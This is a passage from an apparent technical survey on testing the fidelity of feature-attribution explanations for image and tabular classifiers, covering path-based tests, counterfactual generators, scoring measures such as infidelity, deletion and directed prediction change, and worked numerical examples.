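Some recent methods produce an explanation by following a recomputed path. Henry, Ruget and colleagues introduce one such method, SIGMA, in *Self-Guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution*. SIGMA lowers the probability of an image's predicted class step by step. At each step it draws a random pattern of plus and minus signs, one for each pixel, and runs the classifier on the image with this pattern added and with it subtracted. It then moves the image along the pattern in whichever direction lowers the probability, by an amount proportional to the difference between the two results. The path ends when the probability falls below 1%. SIGMA also computes the exact gradient at every position, scales it so that its entries add up to the latest drop in probability, and sums the scaled gradients into a heatmap.

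The steps are proportional, but the random patterns reach quite far from the current image, so they may detect a slope where the exact gradient is almost zero. For a photograph of a ladybird, the integrated-gradients path from a black image quickly reached a plateau, where further gradients added mostly noise, while SIGMA's path declined gradually.

The benefit to the finished heatmaps was modest. Henry and colleagues revealed pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the class probability recovered, with 1 as the best possible score. On 1,000 photographs, SIGMA scored highest for three of four networks, by 0.01 to 0.04, and came second to integrated gradients for the fourth.

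The SIGMA paper also reports that its results hold across a wide range of step sizes. That is reassuring for the heatmaps, but it doesn't carry over to a probability path judged at a fixed length, because SIGMA moves the image as far as it takes for the probability to collapse, and the published results average seven paths. Separate paths from one photograph of a goldfish ended with the network classifying the image as a turtle or as one of two kinds of shark.

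The falling probability along SIGMA's path shows that the classifier is sensitive to many small changes in combination. It doesn't test SIGMA's explanation, because the heatmap doesn't determine the path's direction. The gradient determines it only on average, since a single random pattern over thousands of pixels is nearly at right angles to the gradient.

### Choosing and reporting a step size

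The best reason to choose a path length is that it matches the change the user is asking about. To find the effect of an extra kilogram of body weight, Scholbeck and colleagues use a step of 1 for data in kilograms and 1,000 for data in grams. When the user has no specific change in mind, Löwe, Scholbeck and colleagues (2023) suggest in *fmeffects* using one unit as a default, or a measure of how much the feature varies, such as its standard deviation or a fraction of its interquartile range (the span of the middle half of the data). They advise users to think about the step size in advance. In the worked example, a tester who saw the curves first could make either direction win by stopping at 1 or at 2.

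Another good reason for choosing a particular step size is that the explanation comes with a distance. For a surrogate, this can be the width of the region it was fitted to. For a gradient, Günther and colleagues propose that developers also supply a radius r and a rate δ, and guarantee that between any two inputs within r of the explained one, the gradient changes by at most δ times the distance between them. They prove that a gradient with this guarantee is informative even if the only other thing known about the model is that its slopes are bounded. Knowing only that the slopes are bounded is not enough to make the gradient informative.

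The guarantee limits how much the logit can differ from its first-order prediction, so the tester can also use it to decide how far it is worth moving the input. In the worked example δ is 2, so at a distance of 0.5 the class probability must be between 0.24 and 0.35, and the actual value is 0.25. At a distance of 2, the permitted range is 0.18 to 0.998, so almost no measured probability could count against the explanation.

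Once the path length is settled, the tester can find a suitable step size by halving it until the result stops changing. If the direction is fixed, that happens when extra readings show no new bends in the probability curve. If the direction is recomputed along the way, the end of the path must also settle, as in the example, where the probability goes from 0.33 to 0.60, 0.63 and finally 0.65. If it never settles, the outcome depends on the step size, and the tester should say so.

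A published result should state the step size, the number of steps, the units, the measure of length, and whether the direction was fixed or recomputed. If it was recomputed, the result should also state whether the steps were equal or proportional. It is most useful to add the full curve for each explanation and mark any distance at which the curves cross. The verdict for the worked example would then be that moving along the gradient raises the class probability more than moving along (0, 1) up to a distance of 1.55, and less beyond that.

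## The objection that the path leaves the data

Even with a carefully chosen step size, the path can take the input to a region where there are no real data. The training data did not determine the class probability there, so it may have little to do with the decision on the original input. On this view, a rise or stall in the probability along the path is weak evidence about the explanation.

### A probability of 0.5 far from the data

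Baehrens and colleagues (2010) used a Gaussian process classifier for their triangle example. Near the edge of the data, some of its explanation vectors point away from the triangle, which is the positive class. These vectors are correct because the probability of the positive class rises in that direction, but the reason it rises is unrelated to the triangle.

The classifier computes

p(x) = Φ(f(x) / √(1 + v(x)))

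Φ is an S-shaped function similar to the sigmoid. The score f adds up the input's similarities to the training examples, each multiplied by a learned weight, and v is the model's uncertainty about that score. Far from the data, all the similarities shrink to zero, so f does too, and the class probability p returns to 0.5. An input with f = −1 and v = 0.2 has a class probability of 0.18. Further out, f might be −0.3 and v 0.8, which gives 0.41.

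Part of the gradient even follows the uncertainty directly. Up to a positive factor, the gradient of p is

∇f / √(1 + v) − f∇v / (2(1 + v)^(3/2))

Where f is negative, the second term points towards greater uncertainty. With f fixed at −1, increasing v from 0.2 to 1 raises the class probability from 0.18 to 0.24.

A tester who followed such a vector might take the rise towards 0.5 as support for the explanation. With a Gaussian process, the tester can at least watch v and stop once it exceeds the values typical of real inputs. An ordinary neural network has no comparable measure, and its predictions can be extreme for inputs unlike anything in the training set, as they were for the distorted digits of Goodfellow and colleagues.

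### Invisible changes that flip the class

In image networks, a path can leave the data almost immediately. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) shows a portrait that a classifier labels "not blond". Following the gradient of the class probability produces a picture that the classifier labels "blond" with high confidence, although the person looks the same. The difference between the two pictures resembles unstructured noise. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example.

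Dombrowski and colleagues base their explanation on the manifold hypothesis, which holds that realistic images occupy a thin, curved sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier is trained only on images on the sheet, so its slopes in directions that leave the sheet are poorly determined. The gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary and, with high probability, to the sheet as well.

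Two features are enough to show the effect. Let x₁ be the size of a pen stroke, which varies widely between real images, and x₂ the strength of a faint noise pattern, which stays within 0.01 of zero. A classifier has the logit

z = x₁ + 20x₂

On real images, the noise term changes the logit by at most 0.2. Starting from (−1, 0), a path along the gradient (1, 20) reaches a probability of 0.5 after a distance of 0.05, at about (−0.998, 0.050). The stroke has hardly changed, but the noise is five times its maximum in real images. The noise accounts for 400/401 of the rise in the logit.

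Replacing the 20 with 0 or −20 gives two more classifiers. All three choose the same class for every real image in which x₁ is more than 0.2 from zero. But their gradient paths lead in quite different directions, and the steepness of each path depends almost entirely on a coefficient that the training labels barely constrain. This is the strongest case for the objection, because a user who asks why the classifier chose a class for a real image gets an answer based mostly on something that had almost no effect on the choice.

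Pixel distance does not reveal when an image has left the data. Dombrowski and colleagues measured how far original portraits, adversarial examples and realistic altered portraits were from the training images. The three distributions of distances were indistinguishable in pixel space, but the adversarial examples were further away in the latent space of a generative model. The realistic portraits were made by moving through that same latent space, which partly explains their short distances there. The larger distances of the adversarial examples still support the idea that they had left the data.

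### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to mislead it, changes the slopes in directions that lead away from the data. In a linear model with slopes w, the most harmful move of length ε lowers the logit for the correct class by ε‖w‖. With ε = 0.1, the classifier with a noise coefficient of 20 loses 2.0, enough to misclassify real images with x₁ = −1 or 1. A classifier that gives the noise no weight loses only 0.1 and still classifies them correctly. Training on the altered images therefore pushes the noise coefficient towards zero and turns the gradient towards the stroke. The path from (−1, 0) must then cover a distance of 1 to flip the class, and the stroke changes visibly along it.

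Experiments confirm that suitable training makes small moves less effective. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the network trained with seven-step attacks withstood the 50-step attack on 40.5% of the test photographs, while single-step training gave almost no protection. The seven-step network still failed on most of the photographs, and accuracy figures do not show whether a longer path would turn a dog into a recognisable cat. A tester also cannot use a robust network's path to judge an explanation of the ordinary network it replaced, because the two networks have different gradients.

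### The reply that fidelity concerns the model

Defenders of the test can answer that an explanation is faithful if it matches the model, whether or not the model matches the world. Baehrens and colleagues accept that a model may be wrong about the world, but maintain that its local gradients still explain the model. They illustrate this by fitting a linear model to the triangle data. The model cannot represent the triangle's boundary, and the explanation vectors reproduce its mistake, as faithful explanations should. By the same reasoning, an explanation that points along faint noise is correct if that noise changes the model's output. The user may need to know this, since an attacker or a faulty camera could add such noise.

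Chapman-Rounds, Pazos and colleagues (2019), in *EMAP*, go further and use the smallest change that flips the class as the explanation. Their method trains one neural network to imitate the classifier, then a second to output a change for each input. The second network's training rewards changes that flip the first network's prediction and penalises large ones. They argue that the resulting change is locally meaningful because it points directly to the nearest decision boundary. On two interleaved crescents of points, the explanations were nearly identical to LIME's for the vast majority of inputs. But that dataset has only two features, so it can contain few of the noise directions that cause trouble in images.

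Chapman-Rounds and colleagues also claim that features making up much of the smallest change that flips the class must have contributed substantially to the original classification. The stroke example contradicts this, because at (−1, 0) the noise contributes nothing to the logit but makes up almost all of that change. The change correctly locates the nearest boundary but does not explain the original classification.

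Testing the explanation on real data can settle part of the disagreement. A tester could collect pairs of similar real inputs, use the explanation's slopes to predict the difference in their logits, and compare the predictions with the classifier's output. If the predictions fail while the probability path stays steep, the explanation has passed the path test despite being wrong for the inputs the classifier is used on. If the predictions hold, the explanation also describes the classifier on real data, even if following it as a direction exaggerates minor features. In the stroke example the predictions hold exactly because the model is linear, so 1 and 20 are the right slopes for real images too.

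Training several networks on the same data would give further evidence. Suppose they agree on real images, but moving an input along one network's explanation changes only that network's output. The path then depends on chance differences in training, though the explanation may still be faithful to that network. Whether this behaviour matters depends on the inputs the network will receive, so a developer can check how often inputs like the moved ones occur in use.

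### Latent shift

Many researchers respond to the objection by keeping the moved input realistic. Latent shift, the method that Fontanella and colleagues tried on two brain scans, does this with an autoencoder, whose encoder E turns an image into a code and whose decoder D rebuilds the image. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, describe their aim as "the exact opposite of an adversarial attack". Their method has four steps:

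1. Encode the image x as z = E(x).
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's output f(D(z)) with respect to z.
3. Move z along this gradient to z_λ = z + λ ∂f(D(z))/∂z, for a series of values of λ.
4. Decode each z_λ into an image and run the classifier on it.

The path follows a fixed direction in latent space. The images along it form a short looping video, in which an enlarged heart might shrink as the predicted probability falls. Cohen and colleagues train the autoencoder separately, so the same one works with any differentiable classifier.

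They choose the range of λ so that the prediction falls by 30% and rises by 5%. They also stop extending the path if the prediction starts rising again, so a video can omit the part where the explanation stops working. They plotted the predictions of three chest X-ray classifiers on one image and took the smooth curves as a sign of a good latent representation. But a smooth decoder can hide jumps that would appear in pixel space, so a tester should be cautious about treating smooth curves as evidence about the classifier.

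When the autoencoder's latent code was long, the changes were spotty and did not clearly alter the disease. With shorter codes, the method seemed to control the size of the heart, but if the code was too short, the ribs disappeared. Heatmaps made from the videos overlapped with experts' markings about as well as ordinary gradient maps. For one classifier, the average overlap ranged from 0.02 for a collapsed lung to 0.33 for an enlarged heart, where 1 is a perfect match. When Cohen and colleagues randomised the classifier's layers one after another, these heatmaps changed faster than those of other methods, which is evidence that they depend on the classifier and not only on the autoencoder.

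Two radiologists then judged 240 predictions, half of them false positives, once with ordinary heatmaps and once with latent shift. On a five-point scale, latent shift raised their confidence in correct predictions by 0.15 on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in the false positives should have fallen but rose by 0.04, not a statistically significant change. Cohen and colleagues saw a risk of overconfidence in this result, but added that some of the labels may have been wrong.

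*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a short report on the same study, gives results by condition. For masses, readers' confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false positives. The classifier sometimes mistook a port, a small implanted device, for a mass, and the video exposed the error by shrinking the port. This example shows what a realistic path can reveal, but the study measured readers' confidence, not whether the explanations matched the classifier.

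### Progressive exaggeration

The tester normally chooses a distance and records the probability. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019), the tester instead chooses the change in probability, δ, and the method generates an image to produce it. The method divides the probability range from 0 to 1 into equal bins of width δ. An encoder turns the original image into a code, and a generator produces a new image from that code and a target bin.

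Training the generator involves three requirements:

- The image must look realistic. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- The classifier's output for the new image must be close to f(x) + δ. The training penalises any difference.
- Asking for no change must return the original image, and reversing a change must restore it.

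With δ = 0.1, a successful series of images has probabilities such as 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The probability path is straight by design, so it isn't evidence of local linearity. A tester has to look instead at what changes in the images and how much has to change at each step.

Singla and colleagues tested the method on standard image datasets and medical images, and reported that the generated images looked realistic. They also compared classifiers trained on biased and unbiased data, and reported that the method can detect the bias. Unlike the autoencoder in latent shift, the generator learns from the classifier's outputs and gradients, so explaining a different classifier requires training a new generator.

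### Diffeomorphic counterfactuals

Dombrowski and colleagues use a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network g that turns a list of normally distributed numbers z into an image. Because g is invertible, every image has exactly one code and encoding loses no information. The method computes z = g⁻¹(x) and then repeats the step

z_new = z + λ ∂f_t(g(z))/∂z

where f_t is the probability of the target class. After each step, it decodes the image and runs the classifier, stopping once f_t exceeds a chosen threshold. If that does not happen within a set number of steps, it returns no result. The gradient is new at each position, so this is a recomputed-direction path.

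The chain rule shows why the path stays closer to the data. If J is the table of derivatives of g, a small step in z moves the image by approximately

λ J Jᵀ ∇f_t

The factor JJᵀ shrinks the gradient in directions where real images hardly vary. For the stroke example, let g(z) = (z₁, 0.01z₂), which matches the small spread of the noise. Then JJᵀ multiplies the gradient's second entry by 0.0001, and the direction changes from (1, 20) to (1, 0.002). Starting from (−1, 0), the path now reaches a probability of 0.5 after a distance of 0.96. The noise there is 0.002, well within its normal range.

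Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the altered images stay on the data manifold if the generative model is a well-trained flow. They also use other generative models, which handle larger images but can lose information. In their tests on portraits, the nearest neighbours of the altered images were mainly of the target class, unlike those of adversarial examples. Simple classifiers trained separately also tended to assign the altered images to the target class. These results are evidence that the images acquired real features of that class, but they don't test fidelity, because if a classifier relies on a quirk that no other classifier has, a faithful explanation of it should not transfer to other classifiers.

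### Gradual interventions and the property gradient

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, start with a property that a person can name, such as fur colour. They give an image-editing model a written instruction and increase the strength with which it follows the instruction, for example from 1 to 15. They run the classifier on each edited image and compute

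score = average of |∇ₓF| over all the edited images

Here F is the classifier's output, x is the state of the property, and the slopes are estimated from neighbouring readings. A score of 0.01 means an average change of one percentage point per step.

Taking the absolute value keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. Penzel and Denzler give the example of an age classifier that predicts a higher age as a young person's hair turns grey, then a lower one when it becomes fashionably white. Taking the absolute value also means the score does not show whether the property raises or lowers the probability. To check whether a score could be due to chance, Penzel and Denzler compare it with the scores from 10,000 random reorderings of the readings.

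In their first experiment, they trained one network on ordinary pictures of cats and dogs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. Darkening the fur of a light-coloured dog changed the predictions of both biased networks but not that of the unbiased one. The scores were still close, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Darkening the background gave scores of 0.0006 or less, but these were also statistically significant. Averages over all the dark cats in the test set separated the networks better, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

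The score also predicted whether changing the fur colour would change a network's output. Its accuracy was 84% and 82% for the biased networks, compared with at most 68% for six standard methods, including LIME and integrated gradients. However, Penzel and Denzler compute the score from the network's outputs during the same colour change whose effect it is meant to predict, while the other methods supply only heatmaps of the images before and after. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how good those heatmaps are as explanations.

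Two further experiments did not need an editing model. In one, Penzel and Denzler gradually blended coloured patches into pictures of melanomas, because these patches often appear beside harmless moles in a public collection. For ResNet-18, the score was 0.0053 after training on biased data and 0.0006 with unbiased data, and the biased network came to classify the melanomas as harmless. In the other, they photographed toy animals on a turntable and found that CLIP, a model that matches images to text, recognised them best from the side.

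Even when the changes are realistic, the result can still depend on accidents of training. Penzel and Denzler followed two networks through 100 passes over the training data, and after each pass they turned the hair grey in a photograph of a young person. Both networks classified the original photograph correctly every time, but the score fluctuated strongly even late in training.

### The cost of realistic paths

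A path through a generator may not start at the input being explained. When Cohen and colleagues passed X-rays through their autoencoder without any shift, the predicted probability of disease fell by 0.12 on average for images with the disease. For fluid around the lungs, one classifier's average prediction fell from 0.54 to 0.32. A fall this large can change the predicted class before the tester starts moving the input along the path.

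The generator also changes the direction being tested, which can hide an error in the explanation. Suppose a faulty explanation of the stroke classifier has the wrong sign for the noise and points along (1, −20). Moving the image directly along it lowers the logit by 19.9 per unit of distance, which exposes the error. If the tester first applies the factor JJᵀ, the direction becomes (1, −0.002) and the logit rises by 0.96 per unit, so the faulty explanation passes almost as easily as the correct one, which gives 1.04. Latent shift and diffeomorphic counterfactuals compute a new gradient in latent space instead of starting from a finished explanation, and gradual interventions replace the explanation with a property chosen by the user. A rise or fall in the class probability along any of these paths therefore does not show whether the original explanation is correct.

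A generator can change an image only in ways it has learned, and Cohen and colleagues warn that the path therefore cannot show features the classifier uses if the decoder cannot represent them. Correlations in the training data cause a subtler problem. Dombrowski and colleagues describe a dataset in which every circle is twice as large as every square. They suggest that altered images showing small circles and large squares, neither of which occurs in the data, would reveal a classifier that relies on size. A generator that stayed strictly within the data would have to change size and shape together, so the tester could not tell which of them the classifier uses.

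Editing models can change more than the instruction asks for, so Penzel and Denzler recommend inspecting the edited images. Inspection won't catch changes too faint to see, which prompted the original objection. A tester can partly control for the generator by running the classifier on the unedited image, on its reconstruction, and along random directions in latent space. If random directions change the probability nearly as much as the chosen one, the path is weak evidence that the chosen direction matters. The tester can also repeat the path with a second generator, since Cohen and colleagues found that the range of predictions differed greatly between decoders.

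## Turning paths into scores, and how they compare with other tests

To compare explanation methods over hundreds of inputs, a tester has to reduce each probability path to a number. Let p₀ be the class probability at the original input and p₁ to pₙ the readings after each step. Four simple scores are:

- final change = pₙ − p₀
- average rise = area under the curve ÷ path length − p₀
- share of rising steps = number of steps with pₖ > pₖ₋₁, divided by n
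- distance to the class change = the shortest distance at which the predicted class changes

These scores can lead to different conclusions from the same readings. The table compares the gradient with the direction (0, 1) for the classifier from the discussion of step size, whose logit is −2 + 2x₁ − x₁² + x₂. Both paths again start at the origin and have a length of 2, with steps of 0.5.

| Score | Gradient | (0, 1) |
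|---|---|---|
| Final change | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Average rise | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Share of rising steps | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Distance to the class change | never changes | 2.0 |

The gradient does better on average rise and worse on every other measure, because its curve is higher for most of the path and lower at the end. The curves cross at a distance of 1.55, but the area under the gradient's curve remains larger until the path is about 2.25 long, so the average is slow to reflect a decline.

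The final change in class probability leaves out how the probability changed along the path. It also depends on the starting probability, since a probability of 0.95 can rise by at most 0.05. Inputs with uncertain initial predictions therefore dominate the average when a tester combines many inputs.

The share of rising steps counts a rise of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.1, and it depends on the step size. For the gradient in the table, the share is 100% with one step of 2, 75% with four steps and 70% with twenty. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), which explains networks that predict angles and directions, uses a similar count. It deletes each of the 100 pixels with the largest positive attributions in turn and reports how often the prediction moves against the attributed direction, which would happen half the time by chance.

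The distance to the class change is the easiest score to interpret. For the first loan applicant, the class changes after 0.2 units along the correct explanation and after 0.71 along the faulty one, which has the wrong sign for debt. But a path that never reaches another class has no such distance, and averaging only over the paths that do leaves out the worst failures. Tests that remove features have an equivalent score. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), for example, describes an image whose class changes once about 4% of its pixels are covered in order of importance.

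Some scores count inputs instead of steps. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) shifted one feature at a time by a fixed amount in the inputs to models that predict house prices and wine quality. For house prices, the top-ranked feature moved the prediction more than the bottom-ranked one on 94% of inputs, whether the ranking came from SHAP or LIME. For wine quality, it did so on 74% of inputs with SHAP and 80% with LIME.

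Telling the top feature from the bottom one is easy, though. Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the effects of the top two features had roughly the ratio that their attributions implied. LIME failed this check on 33% of inputs for house prices and 69% for wine, and SHAP failed on 51% and 70%. Some of SHAP's failures are unsurprising, because SHAP values are shares of a difference. Errors of this kind can leave the ranking of features unchanged, but they change the direction of the path, which depends on the ratios between the attributions.

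### The directional score and influence curve of FaithTrace

Yamauchi and colleagues developed two path scores for explanations in words, along with a method, FaithTrace, that selects the words. They split an image classifier into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of internal features z, and a head, which turns z into one logit g_c(z) per class c. They get a direction from a phrase t in three steps:

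1. Fit an aligner, h(z) = Wz + b, that maps the classifier's features to CLIP's codes for the same images. CLIP also has codes for text, so images and phrases become comparable.
2. Compute the cosine similarity s(z, t) between h(z) and CLIP's code for the phrase.
3. Take the gradient of s with respect to z and scale it to length 1. The result, v, is the direction in which the features come to match the phrase fastest.

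The first score is the directional derivative of the class logit:

directional score = ∇g_c(z) · v

The second, the influence curve, uses steps of definite size. Each step is a fraction ρ of the length of z, and ρ doubles from 0.01 to 0.32. At each position, they read the sigmoid of the class margin, which is the lead of class c over its strongest rival:

q(z) = σ(g_c(z) − max_{j≠c} g_j(z))

With two classes, q is the class probability. With more classes, it is at least as large as the class probability, because it ignores all rivals but one. The curve has two halves, both measured from the original features:

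- insertion = q(z + αv) − q(z)
- deletion = q(z) − q(z − αv), with α = ρ‖z‖ in both

Higher values count as more faithful. Adding the values for the six steps gives one number for each half. If q changed in proportion to distance, the longest step alone would contribute half of that sum.

For each prediction, FaithTrace starts with 130 candidate phrases from two language models and outputs those with the highest directional scores. Yamauchi and colleagues compared it with random selection and two earlier methods. Text-To-Concept picks the phrases most similar to the image, while TEXTER picks those most similar to a synthetic image of the features that matter for the decision. The table gives the results for ResNet-18 on 1,000 photographs, with one phrase per photograph.

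| Method | Mean directional score | Negative scores | Insertion sum | Deletion sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random phrase | −0.088 | 83.0% | −0.007 | 0.045 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.024 | 43.8% | −0.007 | 0.051 |
| TEXTER | 0.062 | 30.9% | 0.020 | 0.102 |
| FaithTrace | 0.161 | 3.7% | 0.096 | 0.210 |

FaithTrace also came first on the other four classifiers. The directional scores can be compared only within one classifier, because a step of length 1 can be a large change for one set of features and a small one for another. FaithTrace's mean was 0.060 on an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.425 on a ResNet-50 with different pretraining, but its phrases were not necessarily more faithful on the second. The influence curve uses relative steps, so it is a better basis for comparing classifiers.

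The deletion sums are positive even for random phrases. Moving away from a random phrase usually raises the class logit at first, but the average q falls, presumably because the logits of other classes rise faster. The useful figure is therefore the difference between a method's sum and the random baseline's.

No other method can outscore FaithTrace on the directional score, because FaithTrace uses that score to select its phrases from the same candidates. The comparison is more informative about the other methods. It shows, for example, that TEXTER's phrases reach on average only 39% of the highest available score.

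The influence curve is a partly independent check on the directional score. In a standard ResNet, the head is a single linear layer, so the class logit changes at the same rate however far the features move. The curve adds only the effects of the rival classes' logits and the sigmoid's curvature, but these can give its insertion sum the opposite sign from the directional score. For a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, the phrase "pointed crest" had a directional score of −0.443 but an insertion sum of 0.027, because the class gained on its strongest rival even as its own logit fell.

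Yamauchi and colleagues offer two further checks. They generated images whose features matched z after a long move along v, and for "vibrant blue plumage" the image showed blue, feather-like structures. This is evidence that the direction corresponds to the phrase, but not that the classifier relied on it. They also examined misclassified photographs, including a jay that the classifier labelled a little blue heron. FaithTrace's phrase for that photograph was "wetland habitat", and most training photographs of that species show wetlands.

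The heron example is the best independent evidence in the paper, because FaithTrace did not use the training photographs to choose the phrase. But it is a single case, and Yamauchi and colleagues did not test whether the error disappears against another background. A stronger check would be to train a classifier with a known bias and see whether the selected phrases describe that bias. For the 100 misclassified images per classifier, the paper reports only the two scores, so the selection problem applies there too.

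### Random changes and removed features

Infidelity, which *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduced, replaces the path with random changes around the input. If φ is the explanation, s the model's score and I a random change, then

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

The first term is the change the explanation predicts and the bracket is the actual change, so lower infidelity is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the explanation with the lowest infidelity is a generalised least-squares fit. That fit is SmoothGrad when the noise is Gaussian with equal width in every feature.

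Infidelity therefore differs from a path test in two ways. It depends on an explanation's length, so doubling every number in a correct gradient makes infidelity worse but leaves the path unchanged. It also samples changes in all directions, which can cancel curvature that a path would reveal. In the classifier above, with noise of width σ, the gradient (2, 1) has an infidelity of 3σ⁴ and (0, 1) has 4σ² + 3σ⁴. The gradient has lower infidelity at every width, although (0, 1) does better on longer paths.

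Deletion and insertion tests use only the ranking of the features. *RISE* (2018) made them a standard for images. In the deletion test, the tester removes pixels in order of importance, for instance by painting them black, and records the class probability along the way. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Averaged over several fractions r of the image, the scores are

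- deletion = average of p(x with the top-ranked fraction r removed), where lower is better
- insertion = average of p(x with only the top-ranked fraction r kept), where higher is better

The deletion and insertion tests can favour different explanations. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply concentrated maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion. It recommends deletion because that test starts from the real image and stays close to it in the early steps, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image.

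Each step of a deletion test moves a feature to its baseline value, which may be higher or lower than its current value. A gradient predicts what happens when a feature rises, so the test can mark a correct gradient as wrong. Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct for this. They start from the ordinary prediction change at each step t, with xₜ for the input after that step:

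PCₜ = s(xₜ) − s(xₜ₋₁)

Then they multiply it by two signs, where aᵢ is the attribution of the feature that changes, xᵢ its original value and bᵢ its baseline:

DPCₜ = sign(aᵢ) · sign(xᵢ − bᵢ) · PCₜ

DPC stands for directed prediction change. In the paper's formula, the second sign is that of the altered feature, but the text describes it as the direction of the change. With the formula as written here, a step gives a negative value if the attribution has the right sign. The final score compares removing features from most to least relevant with removing them from least to most relevant, and gives early steps more weight.

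### One loan applicant, four tests

The loan model's logit, 1.6x₁ − 1.2x₂, is linear, so its gradient predicts the change in the logit exactly, however far the input moves. One applicant's income is 1 standard deviation below average, and their debt is 0.5 standard deviations below average. With the average applicant as the baseline, income contributes −1.6 to the logit and debt contributes +0.6. The table compares the gradient with these two contributions, using logits throughout.

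| Test | Better if | Gradient (1.6, −1.2) | Shares (−1.6, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, change per unit moved | higher | +2.00 | −1.92 |
| Infidelity, Gaussian noise of width 0.2 | lower | 0 | 0.54 |
| Deletion, average logit after each removal | lower | +0.3 | −0.8 |
| DPC for income and for debt | lower | −1.6 and −0.6 | +1.6 and +0.6 |

Both explanations are right about the model, but only the deletion test ranks the shares above the gradient. The gradient puts income first. Setting this applicant's low income to the average raises the logit from −1.0 to 0.6, which the deletion test counts as an error. The shares correctly put debt first, because the applicant's low debt is the only feature that helps.

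All four tests agree if income and debt are both exactly 1 above average. Each share then equals its slope, so the two explanations are identical.

DPC corrects for the direction of a change but not for its size. If the applicant's debt were 2 standard deviations below average, setting it to the average would change the logit by 2.4, compared with 1.6 for income. Removing features in the gradient's order would then produce the larger change second, which would worsen the gradient's score even though the gradient is exact. A path along the gradient avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how far each feature is from a baseline.

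### How Directed Prediction Change performed

Iselborn and colleagues compared 4,744 explanation set-ups, from seven methods with many settings each. They used credit records and photographs of skin lesions, with one linear model and one neural network for each dataset. Under the ordinary prediction change, the gradient did little better than random numbers even on the linear models, where it is the correct local explanation. They prove that integrated gradients get the best possible score for linear models under this measure. With DPC, the gradient came out well ahead on the linear models.

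DPC also takes less computation than infidelity, which needs many random changes for a stable average. On the skin images, infidelity took 640 runs of the model for each explanation and DPC took 40. DPC's median running time was lower by a factor of 9.91 and its mean by a factor of 8.30. DPC gives the same result every time, whereas the infidelity estimates varied so much that the ranges for different methods overlapped.

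A repeatable score can still be wrong, so it matters how well DPC and infidelity agree. Higher is better for DPC and lower is better for infidelity, so their rank correlation should be negative. Without LIME, the correlation was between −0.42 and −0.71 for the four models, which is moderate agreement. For LIME's settings alone, the correlation was −0.83 and −0.64 for two models, −0.07 for the linear model on skin images, and +0.70 for the neural network on credit records.

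Iselborn and colleagues attribute the last two figures to outliers and to infidelity values that hardly differ, and count both figures in DPC's favour. That is possible, but disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. They also acknowledge that DPC is less accurate on images. Each step on an image changes many pixels at once, raising some values and lowering others, and may produce an input unlike the data.

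### Three criteria, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements usually reflect different questions rather than measurement error. They rewrite eight published criteria in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. Infidelity, for example, changes the input at random, measures the squared error of the prediction, and averages the results.

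A fixed-direction path fits this scheme. The altered inputs are the points along the path, the favourable response is a rise in the class probability, and averaging gives a score close to the average rise. A recomputed-direction path does not fit, because recomputing the direction uses the model's gradients, and the scheme does not allow further use of the model to choose the altered inputs.

To prove that criteria can conflict, they use a model with four on-off features. The score is 20 with all four on, and switching off one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations on infidelity and on two tests that use only the top two features. Sufficiency is the drop in score when the tester keeps only those two, and comprehensiveness is the drop when the tester removes them.

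| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation wins on one criterion, because the first feature matters most while the other three are on, but the first two features alone produce a score of only 1. A path test needs values between on and off. With multilinear interpolation, which makes the score linear in each feature separately, the gradient at the input is (12, 3, 2, 1), and a path test with tiny steps ranks the explanations in the same order as infidelity. This agreement follows from the gradient's built-in advantage at short distances, so it doesn't show which criterion is right.

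Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing a criterion based on the explanation's purpose. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which states the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. One version of Shapley values splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries.

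Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. The notice would therefore not prompt an applicant with an error in one of those two entries to check it. If the notice is meant to help applicants find errors, changing one factor at a time and running the model again is a better test than checking how the difference is divided among the factors. But this test misses cases where either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because correcting only one of them has no effect.

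### High insertion scores by another internal route

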